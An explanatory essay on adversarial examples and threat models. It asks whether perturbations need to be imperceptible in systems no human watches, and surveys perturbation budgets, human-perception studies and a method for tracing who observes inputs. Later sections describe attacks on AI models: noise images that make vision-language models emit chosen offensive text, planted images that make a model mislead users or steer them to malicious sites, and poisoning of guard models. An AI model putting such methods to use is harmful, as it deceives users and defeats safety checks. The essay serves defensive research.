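# Whether adversarial inputs need to be imperceptible when no human sees them

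## Adversarial inputs and how invisibility became the standard limit

An adversarial input, which the research literature mostly calls an "adversarial example", is one that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. It may be an email sent to a spam filter, a program given to a malware scanner, a face shown to a face-recognition lock or a web page given to a language model. Attackers use these inputs on models that are already in operation. Tampering with the data a model learns from is a separate attack called poisoning.

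The best-known adversarial inputs are pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly and changed each pixel by about one brightness step. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labelled the new one a gibbon. The change an attacker makes to an ordinary input is called the perturbation, and most research since then has limited the attacker to perturbations that a person would not notice. Yet many deployed systems act on inputs that no person has looked at, and it is not obvious why someone attacking those systems should care how the input looks.

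### The threat model

A claim that a system is secure has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Biggio and Roli (2017) build their framework from these parts in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks along the same lines.

Suppose an attacker wants a scanner to label one malicious program "harmless". (Another attacker might want to cause so many errors that the scanner's owner has to switch it off.) The attacker's knowledge can range from every detail of the scanner (the white-box setting) to only its labels for files the attacker submits (the black-box setting). Biggio and Roli point out that attackers always know something; anyone who attacks a classifier of animals, for example, knows at least that it learned from pictures of animals. The attacker can write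 the malicious program in any way, provided that it still does its damage.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "action space" for the set of inputs that an attacker is able and willing to submit. Our malware author could submit a file of random bytes, but would gain nothing by it. A person walking up to a face-recognition gate could wear a grotesque mask, but will not if a guard is standing there. Requiring an input to look normal assumes that the attacker is unwilling to submit a strange-looking one because, as at the gate, someone would see it.

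### Measuring the size of a change

Calling a change small requires a way to measure the distance between the original input and the changed one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distance measures in wide use. As an example, a grey picture of four pixels might have brightness values of 50, 120, 120 and 200. Ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that brightness runs from 0 to 1.

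The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ at all. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. Here are three perturbations of the same picture.

| Perturbation | Change in brightness steps | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel a little | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 4 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
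| One pixel a lot | 0, 0, +100, 0 | 1 | 100/255 ≈ 0.392 | 100/255 ≈ 0.392 |
| Two pixels slightly | +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 5/255 ≈ 0.020 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

Which change is smallest depends on the distance used. The jump of one pixel from mid-grey to near-white, which a person would probably spot first, is the smallest change by L0 but by far the largest by L2 and L∞.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation that a threat model allows. A common budget for small colour photographs is an L∞ distance of 8/255. Under this budget, every pixel's red, green and blue values can all change at once, each by up to eight brightness steps, or about three per cent of the full range. A value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. In the table, "every pixel a little" uses exactly this budget, and "one pixel a lot" exceeds it.

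### The standard rule

When Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the papers that propose defences, they found that well over fifty shared one set of rules, though many never stated it. The attacker receives an ordinary input, drawn at random from the data, together with its correct label. The attacker may then add any perturbation whose size stays within ε, and looks for the one that does the most harm:

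**δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε**

In this formula, x is the ordinary input, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and y is its correct label. δ (delta) is the perturbation, with one number for each number in x, so the model receives x + δ. L is the loss, which training reduces; it grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of δ, where p is 0, 2 or ∞ depending on which distance is used. "Arg max" means "the δ for which the loss is greatest", and δ_adv is that δ. The usual score is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the attacker adds δ_adv.

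So the attacker must start from a randomly chosen input and keep the result close to it, within the budget. Neither restriction applies to malware authors, who write their own code.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that so small a δ can change a model's output because many small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. With 10,000 values, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum shifts by 10, although no single value has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. Adding pixels increases the shift without increasing the L∞ distance.

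"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a neural network, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behaves enough like one for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in its output. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss to find the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. It then moves every pixel by ε in that direction, in a single step. Later attacks take many smaller steps and, after each one, bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit.

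### From spam filters to photographs

The first attackers in this literature were spammers, whose changes did not need to be invisible. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game with penalties on both sides. In its experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for every spam message that the filter lets through and loses one point for each word added or swapped for a synonym, so the spammer can make about 20 changes before the penalties cancel the gain. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words. On a test collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94 before any tampering, all 481 when the spammer could add innocent words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap synonyms.

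The recipient could see all of those added words. The spammer was limited by the need to sell the product. According to the paper, spammers will not alter their emails "to the point where they no longer help sell" it.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, expressed this limit as a distance from the email with the best sales pitch. Each change to that email adds to the distance, and some changes, such as removing the product's name, add more than others. If every word has the same weight, the distance is the number of words changed, which is the L0 distance. A mathematical measure of small changes therefore existed eight years before the work on photographs, but it represented lost sales.

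Biggio and Roli report that from 2005, besides changing words, spammers also put their message inside an attached picture, and that when filters began to read text in pictures, spammers covered the pictures with noise. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the spammer makes such an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a perturbation.

The small perturbations that now dominate the field came from a different line of work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether a network that labels a picture correctly also labels very similar pictures correctly. They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation, by L2 distance, that produced that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They succeeded on every sample they tried. In one set of photographs, they made the network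 AlexNet label every one "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

Random noise did far less damage than designed perturbations. A classifier still identified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero.

The group's work did not involve an attacker, although it used the word "adversarial". According to Biggio and Roli, the group was trying to interpret and visualise what networks learn, and expected that changing a label would require a visible change to the object or its background. Looking for the smallest change suited that purpose, because a smaller change made the network's behaviour stranger. Biggio's own group developed similar gradient-based attacks at about the same time, but it was working on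 security and trying to evade spam and malware detectors.

The meaning of the budget then changed more than once. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced ε by arguing that a classifier should ignore differences too small for a sensor, such as a camera, to record. But their experiments on handwritten digits used an ε of 0.25, a visible change equal to a quarter of the full brightness range. They justified this value by arguing that people can still read the digits easily.

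In papers on defence, researchers began to assume that attackers would keep their changes small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that keeping the perturbation small is "essential for adversarial samples to remain undetected, notably by humans". The attacks they wanted to prevent included malware that evades a detector and illegal financial operations that evade fraud detection, though it is far from clear that a human would be looking at either.

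Two years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the assumption part of a training method. They write S for the set of perturbations open to the attacker, and for pictures they choose S to capture "perceptual similarity". Training then becomes a contest:

**min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

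The inner part of the formula represents the attacker, who picks the worst perturbation in S for each input. The outer part represents the defender, who adjusts the model's parameters θ so that even the worst perturbation does little harm. If the defender gets the loss low enough, no perturbation in S fools the model. Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, and 46 per cent on small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. This was a large advance, and the formula made clear what a defence should achieve. But a guarantee of this form covers only perturbations in S, and the choice of S was based on a judgement about human eyesight.

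### Two definitions

By then the limit had become part of the definition. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small or invisible change. Carlini and Wagner describe hidden voice commands, sounds that a phone interprets as speech and a person does not, which an attacker could use to send the phone to a malicious web page. They note in a footnote that, strictly speaking, these are not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble an original input.

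The broad definition does not require resemblance. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that post, had used the narrow definition in 2014. In a talk, Goodfellow (2018) recalled coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, acknowledged that the field had no standard definition, and favored the broad one. Gilmer and colleagues also use the broad definition.

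Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible. They wanted to fool people, which that requirement would make impossible by definition, since changing what someone takes a picture to show changes what that person perceives. They showed 38 volunteers pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, with perturbations of 32 brightness steps, large enough to notice on the screen, and found that the perturbations influenced which object people reported.

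The narrow definition has survived all this. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens by defining an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that comes from a small perturbation of a real one. That definition works well for a mathematical study of how networks respond to small changes. It becomes a problem in a threat model, where it turns into a claim about what an attacker can or will do. Under the broad definition, that claim needs its own justification, which has usually been that a person would notice a larger change. That justification doesn't apply when a program scans uploaded files and acts on the results without anyone looking at the files.

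## What the invisibility limit is for, and whether it survives without a viewer

The limit on perturbations has three purposes. It keeps people from noticing the attack. It also fixes the right answer, because a photograph of a cat that has changed by less than anyone can see is still a photograph of a cat, and a model that classifies it as a truck is wrong. Finally, it makes robustness measurable, since two groups that agree on a distance measure and an ε can run the same test on their models and compare the results.

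Only hiding the attack depends on a human viewer, so in a system no one watches, the limit could lose that purpose and keep the other two. A scanner running in an empty building still gives right and wrong answers, and its owner may still want to compare it with a rival product.

### The argument from the absent viewer

Two papers supply most of the case against the limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would need changes that nobody could detect, and found none. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that people cannot always police the inputs of a model that runs at scale, so an attacker can wait until no one is watching. Together, their points make the following argument:

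1. A threat model should restrict the attacker only in ways that the attacker's situation does.
2. Attackers need to keep their changes invisible only if a visible change would cost them something.
3. A visible change costs them something only if someone sees the input, objects to it and can act.
4. In many deployed systems, nobody sees the input.
5. So the threat models for those systems should not require invisible changes.

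Anyone who wants to keep the limit for such a system has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 applies to people who make security claims. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security to give at least one convincing real example, and they examine the examples others have given. A popular one is a stop sign altered so subtly that only self-driving cars misread it. But someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Another is a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger amount. If a teller later compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction, the mismatch will only get the transaction reversed sooner, so ordinary forgery may work better.

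That search took place in 2018, and a better candidate has since appeared. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack on guard models, which screen requests to an AI service and block the unsafe ones. The attacker alters harmless pictures so that the guard model will classify them as unsafe, then posts them in public places online. The service then refuses requests that include the pictures. The attack works only if people outside the service keep sharing the pictures, so the paper requires that those people not detect the tampering.

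Even here, the attacker does not need the changes to be invisible. The picture only has to avoid arousing suspicion, which allows much larger changes. The people who pass it on have usually not seen the original, and they often share grainy or badly compressed pictures.

A viewer can also notice the change and not object, which is why premise 3 includes the words "objects to it". Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright detector. The audience can see the cropping but doesn't object, because it wants to watch the fight.

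The argument is most likely to overreach at premise 4. Borji's example is a system that verifies millions of faces, where having a person check each one would defeat the purpose of automating it. The example is convincing for checks made before the system acts, but it doesn't support Borji's broader conclusion that "there is no point in assuming imperceptibility". Few systems have inputs that nobody ever looks at. Staff may review a sample every week, customers complain, and investigators examine the records after money is lost. An attacker who strikes once may not care what an investigator finds next month, but one who plans to use the same trick every day will. The premise therefore has to specify when someone looks, and the conclusion holds only for attackers who by then have got what they wanted and have nothing left to lose.

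People who keep the limit should give the same detail. *AESOP* (2026), which describes an attack that overloads multi-model pipelines, bounds its perturbations "to preserve visual plausibility". Plausibility matters only if someone looks at the inputs and would step in if they looked wrong, so a threat model that relies on this should identify that person.

Biggio and Roli make a different objection, which applies whether or not a human sees the input. They say the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so it tends to stop as soon as the model's answer flips. Real attackers have no reason to stop there. They do better to use whatever changes are available to find the input that the model gets wrong most confidently, which is also more likely to fool a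 different model. Biggio and Roli add that a test with minimal changes shows only how large a change an attack needs on average, and gives no guarantee about the worst an attack can do within a given limit on the size of the change.

This objection doesn't remove the need for a budget. A maximum-confidence attack also needs a limit to search within, and Biggio and Roli's own version has one. They argue that an attacker will go right up to that limit.

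### What attackers gain from subtlety

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives the usual reason for studying invisible changes. If a person recognises an attack, ordinary measures, such as detaining someone in disguise, can often prevent the harm. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) likewise warns that prominent noise makes detection by people more likely, and it treats detection by a program as a separate risk. This reasoning holds for a face-recognition gate only if the gate has a guard.

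A subtle attack still has some advantages at the unstaffed gate. Gilmer and colleagues concede that it may be easier to deny afterwards, and that the attacker may be able to use it for longer before anyone discovers it. But they point out that an attacker who cannot find an undetectable change that works can still use a more obvious one, or start from a different input. A defense therefore needs to stop noticeable changes as well as subtle ones.

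So this defence of the limit can justify too much as well. Attackers also prefer attacks that are cheap and quick. If every preference counted as a constraint, a threat model could exclude any attack that took some effort, and the defender would be protected only against attackers who make little effort.

Even if invisibility is only an advantage to the attacker, the advantage can be large enough to work like a constraint. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100 to someone, and detection would lose them an account worth $10,000. If a visible input has a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is $500, and a sensible attacker will not submit it. If the chance is half a per cent, the expected loss is $50 and the attack is worthwhile. Visibility reduces the attacker's expected gain, much as each changed word does for the spammer in the 2004 work on spam filters. To predict whether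 an attacker will be subtle, the defender needs to know roughly how likely detection is and how much the attacker would lose.

### Distance as a stand-in for what people see

If a person does see the input and the attacker must avoid notice, the threat model needs a way to tell which changes that person would notice. Researchers have mostly used distances such as L0, L2 and L∞ for this. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used such distances. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that the distances match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

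These distances match visibility poorly in both directions. Gilmer and colleagues observe that people would hardly notice a picture moving sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures this is a large change by any of these distances. Where a black area meets a white one, the shift switches some pixels between black and white, so the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the common limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues measured two small colour pictures that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. The pictures still looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed, some by 87% or more of the full range.

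To test the other direction, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to each identify 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool a model without trying to mislead people, and a third saw pictures altered, within a similar distance, to fool people as well. The models were two of the robust ones Mądry's group had trained. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

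| Pictures and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L0: 4 to 5% of pixels changed on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Colour photographs, L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Colour photographs, L∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member edited the digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible, and people then almost always read a different digit. The results for photographs are weaker evidence about current practice. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people with a smaller budget. They also asked participants what the picture showed, so someone could notice strange specks all over a frog and still answer "frog".

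Sen and colleagues, who make this criticism, directly measured when people notice a perturbation. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The ten kinds of perturbation ranged from changing a single colour value in one pixel to making changes across the whole picture, and two were produced by standard attacks. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks.

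If a distance measure matched perception, people would notice changes to a given photograph at the same distance for every kind of perturbation, so the largest of the ten distances divided by the smallest would be 1. Sen and colleagues found a ratio of about 14 for L∞ on every photograph and between 90 and 143 for L2, using the median participant and excluding trials in which people gave up. Measures based on image quality or on the internal features of a neural network did worse. Single-pixel changes probably account for much of this variation, since participants gave up on them about half the time. But the distances also differed for other perturbations. In the macaw photograph, people noticed one standard attack at an L2 distance of 1,049 brightness steps, and a change to every pixel only at 4,402.

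Two of their examples show that a budget of eight brightness steps doesn't match what people notice. When they altered a small rectangle in the middle of the cat, the median participant noticed nothing until the change reached 35 steps, but the classifier began to call the cat a lynx at 20. A defender who considered only changes of up to eight steps would miss an attack that people also miss. When they altered the panda with the fast gradient sign method, people noticed the change at four steps, half the budget. The participants could flip back to the original picture, which most viewers can't do, so they probably noticed more than a reviewer would.

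Later work also found that alterations made with the same budget can look very different. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people picked out the most visibly altered half of a set of pictures from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps. They chose 84 per cent of one attack's pictures and about 30 per cent of another's. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers did no better than chance at identifying faces altered by up to four steps, and identified about 61 per cent at eight.

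Some researchers now describe their budgets more cautiously. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a budget of 8/255, makes "no claim of invisibility", and compares the effect to cropping two pixels from a picture and resizing it.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

In an unattended pipeline, nobody notices any of these changes. The mismatch matters more because a small distance does not guarantee that the right answer stays the same. The hand-edited digits are evidence of this, since people confidently read them as other digits.

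Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an attack. They looked for changes within the perturbation limit that alter the correct answer but not the model's, the reverse of the usual adversarial input. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some robust models still classify it as a 3.

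Their program takes a picture of a digit and searches the training data for the most similar picture of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original to look more like that picture, without exceeding the budget. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful when at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21 of 100 digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and on 37 with a budget of 0.4. When one of the researchers edited the digits by hand, the success rate at 0.4 was 88 per cent.

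They then tried the altered digits on a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 per cent of test digits, a proof showed that no change within an L∞ distance of 0.4 could make the model give any label but the original. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the model gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the human labellers on only 63 per cent. It agreed with them on 12 per cent of the hand-edited digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right for every change within that distance.

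Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's answer matched the new label a third of the time, and the answer of a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, gives the extreme case of a model that returns the same answer for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. A content filter with no human reviewer could fail in a similar but milder way. If a banned picture lay within ε of a permitted one, a filter trained to ignore differences of that size would let the banned picture through.

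Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance, which might fix this, is as hard to build as a perfect model. A perfect distance would put every picture closer to all pictures with the same right answer than to any picture with a different one. With one labelled example of each kind, we could then label any new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, so we would already have solved the original task.

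Handwritten digits are unusually simple, and budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are far larger than 8/255, but small budgets do not remove the problem altogether. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked versions of small colour photographs that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy under such attacks would also level off near 90 per cent. Some of the pictures no longer match their original labels, so a model that scored 100 per cent would be mislabelling them.

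In some unattended systems, the defender can determine the right answer without measuring how far an input is from the original. For example, the defender can run a suspect program in isolation and see whether it does any damage. There is no such test for photographs, and the alternative to measuring distance is usually to ask people what a photograph shows.

### A rule that makes results comparable

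Goodfellow defends the limit as a way to label new inputs, which does not depend on a viewer. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow explains that attackers can submit any input they like, while researchers have labels only for the inputs in their datasets. Researchers get new inputs to test by assuming that everything close to a labelled picture has the same label. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit fly in biology, which is simple to study and may teach us about more complicated things. Goodfellow writes that the game "shouldn't be primarily about human perception" and is "not a current, applied security problem", but adds in a note to the paper with Gilmer that such basic research may later have implications for security.

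This is a good reason to keep studying small perturbations, but it does not refute the argument that perturbations need not be imperceptible when no human sees the input. Goodfellow accepts that the limit does not describe a real attacker. Results from the toy game matter for a deployed system only if they also hold there.

Bad results under the invisibility limit mostly still hold when no human sees the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This inference is safe for an attacker who can upload any file, since they can also upload a slightly altered one. It is less safe for an attacker who has to hold a printed picture in front of a camera, because they cannot control every pixel.

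Good results do not carry over in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and others had hoped a solution to the toy problem would help with other problems. In practice, the best defences trained directly on the test, and the gains seemed not to extend to other kinds of attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes an attack that makes very large changes, covering a picture in colour noise while holding the model's original answer fixed. On small photographs, the attacked model kept every label, while a second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 49 per cent of the pictures. A trial with five people also found a gap between people and the model. A model's resistance to small perturbations was unrelated to its resistance to these large ones.

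Without the invisibility limit, however, it is harder to tell whether a defence has made any progress. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against large language models, describes robustness to small perturbations as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved but is at least clearly defined. The newer problems are harder to define and evaluate. Someone who drops the limit for an unattended pipeline therefore still has to specify which inputs the attacker can submit, precisely enough for another team to run the same test.

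## Finding out who or what sees an input

Anyone who writes a threat model that requires the attacker to stay hidden should be able to name the person or program the attacker is hiding from. They can find out by following an input through the system, from the moment the attacker submits it until a person or program acts on it.

### Tracing an input

The trace starts with a list of every place the input goes. The model is only one of them. Software may resize a picture, or extract the text from a document, before the model receives it. The model's output may then pass to a second model, to hand-written rules or to a member of staff before the system acts, and a copy of the input may stay in a log. At each of these places there are five things to find out:

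1. Who or what observes the input. An observer is any person or program that sees the input and could act on what it sees.
2. In what form. A person may see a web page as the browser displays it while a program reads the underlying code, and either version can contain something the other lacks.
3. Whether the observer sees the input before or after the system acts. Someone who looks first can prevent the harm. Someone who looks afterwards, like an official reviewing number-plate photographs or a teller checking a cheque, can at most undo it.
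4. What share of inputs the observer sees.
5. What the observer can do. An employee who can see uploads but has no way to stop or report one does not limit the attacker.

The answers give a rough estimate of the chance that a strange-looking input will be rejected. If reviewers see 2 per cent of inputs before the system acts, and would reject half of the strange-looking ones they see, that chance is 1 per cent. The attacker described earlier, who stands to gain $100 or lose an account worth $10,000, would roughly break even. The calculation assumes that reviewers pick inputs at random, which they often don't.

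### What the observer wants

When tracing an input shows that a person sees it, it matters whether that person would try to stop the attack, as a security guard would. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, several people are banned from an area and want to get any one of their group inside. Cameras compare every face with a list of banned people. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. The attackers can therefore send whichever of them is easiest to disguise, using any make-up or prosthetics that leave the face looking real and mostly uncovered. The disguised face does not have to resemble the attacker's own, because the guards have never seen it. It only has to look like some real person's face, which is a much looser limit than a small perturbation.

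If the guards go home and the cameras stay on, disguises also no longer need to look realistic to a person. Gilmer and colleagues class this as an unconstrained attack, in which attackers can wear or hold up anything they can physically make, including a patterned mask that no guard would let past. Testing the software with realistic disguises would reveal little about how it performs at an unstaffed door.

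Giving the guards more to do has the opposite effect. Suppose the door opens only for people on an approved list, and a guard compares each visitor with the picture the software matched. An attacker must then look like one particular person to both the software and the guard. Gilmer and colleagues expect such an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the specially designed glasses that other researchers used against face recognition.

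A bystander who hears a voice command is closer to neutral. An attacker might hide a command in a voicemail or television advertisement to make a device such as an Amazon Echo unlock a security system or buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if someone is in the room and listening. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the device must also not answer aloud, because a bystander who hears it announce an order learns of the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind that has little reason to disguise the command. Tracing who might notice the attack therefore requires checking the system's output as well as its input.

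People hear some hidden voice commands as noise, but researchers have also made recordings that carry a command while remaining 99 per cent similar to the original audio. A short burst of noise may not arouse much more suspicion than a nearly perfect recording. Gilmer and colleagues say that this depends on where the device is.

People who watch a pirated boxing match are collaborating with the pirates. Pirates crop the picture, re-film television screens or hide films inside 360-degree videos, and viewers accept this as long as they can still enjoy what they are watching. Someone who harasses another person by posting compromising pictures of them faces a similar limit when trying to get past a social network's filter, because the pictures must still clearly show that person. Gilmer and colleagues describe the viewers in this case as neutral. A neutral viewer may well report the picture,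 while the boxing fans have no reason to report the stream.

### Observers elsewhere in the system

Someone who studied only the model would miss the people who see its inputs. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after inspecting deployed systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component. An attacker who needs twenty tries gives each observer twenty chances to notice. The researchers suggest that a system should stop responding after several wrong inputs.

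A single Facebook post can have many observers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes someone trying to post a pornographic picture with text that lures people to a link. The post has to get through four layers of software in Facebook's defence against spam.

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting |
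| Access | Whether the account is fake, or the permission to post is stolen |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's, for example in whom it contacts and how fast it acts |
| Application | Whether the content breaks the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech |

The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack operate mostly in the application layer, and Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) note in slides about their paper that few events reach that layer. Making a picture look ordinary doesn't help a spammer whose account is sending hundreds of messages a minute. A study that tests only a nudity detector therefore omits most of the defenses the spammer has to get past.

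After these layers, another program decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand proof that the user is human, or wait. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Some may keep their posts inconspicuous because they don't know who or what is watching. A threat model should not assume that all spammers will do this, because others may guess differently.

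People enter the picture in the same paper's account of a commercial phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a real company's website in order to steal passwords. The detector examines screenshots for logos, login forms and similar features, and gives each page a score, which it uses to block or allow the page automatically. If the score leaves the detector unsure, the page also goes to security analysts. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and 9,174 of them fell into this uncertain group. The trace for a phishing page looks roughly like this:

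| Observer | Form | When | Share seen | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Screenshot | Before the page is blocked or allowed | Every page submitted | Block, allow or refer to analysts |
| Security analysts | Screenshot | After the detector has scored the page | 9,174 of hundreds of thousands | Label the page, which improves the detector |
| Intended victim | Page in a browser | If the detector has not blocked it | Every page the victim opens | Leave, report the page or enter a password |

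On these figures, the analysts saw fewer than one page in twenty. An attacker's chance of human review can't be read from that share, because the analysts see the pages that confuse the detector. An evasion that only moves a page's score from "phishing" to "unsure" sends an analyst a page that no one would otherwise have looked at.

This gives attackers another reason to avoid minimum-distance attacks, which leave the input close to the boundary between two answers, where this detector refers inputs to analysts. A maximum-confidence attack moves the input further from the boundary, so the page may look stranger but is less likely to reach an analyst.

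Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Most of the others were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because they had a new logo. The changes in those 100 pages were easy to see: 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 13 had no logo at all. This is good evidence that real attackers make visible changes, but weaker evidence about which changes work best, since pages that fooled the detector outright never entered the sample.

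### Who sees the picture

Early attacks on models that read both pictures and text show that the need for stealth depends on who the attacker is. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) distinguish a malicious user, who wants the model to produce something its developer forbids, from a malicious third party, who plants material for an honest user's model to read. The malicious user is the only person sure to see the picture, and they note that such a user has no need for stealth, while a third party may face stricter limits.

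Carlini and colleagues' experiments fit the case where the user is malicious. Each attack starts from a picture of random noise, allows an arbitrarily large ε, and adjusts the pixels for up to 500 steps, until the model starts its reply with a chosen offensive phrase. The attack succeeded every time on every model they tried. They measured the perturbations only to show how easy the attack was, and saw "no inherent reason" to make them small.

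In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) study an outside attacker who puts altered pictures online so that a model will give honest users false information or send them to a malicious website. These users see the picture and might distrust it if it looked odd, so Schlarmann and Hein limit the changes to an L∞ distance of 1/255 or 4/255. They criticise a similar attack by other researchers that had no limit, because users would notice the changes.

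The honest user makes the attack harder. The table shows how often the model OpenFlamingo produced exactly the caption that the attacker wanted.

| Caption the attacker wanted | L∞ budget 1/255 | L∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 52% | 100% |
| A false report of severe side effects after vaccination | 4% | 84% |

More computing makes up for some of this. In a separate test on 100 pictures with the smaller budget, raising the number of search steps from 500 to 5,000 increased the success rate from 56 to 83 per cent. Changes made with the larger budget may also be easier to notice than its size suggests. In the perception experiment described earlier, people who could flip back to the original noticed one standard attack at four brightness steps.

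A full trace shows that the user sees the caption as well as the image. If a photograph of horses comes with advice to reset a password, the user may become suspicious even if the photograph looks clean. Schlarmann and Hein argue that people might trust the caption because the model is usually reliable. The threat model depends on this assumption about human behaviour as much as on the perturbation budget.

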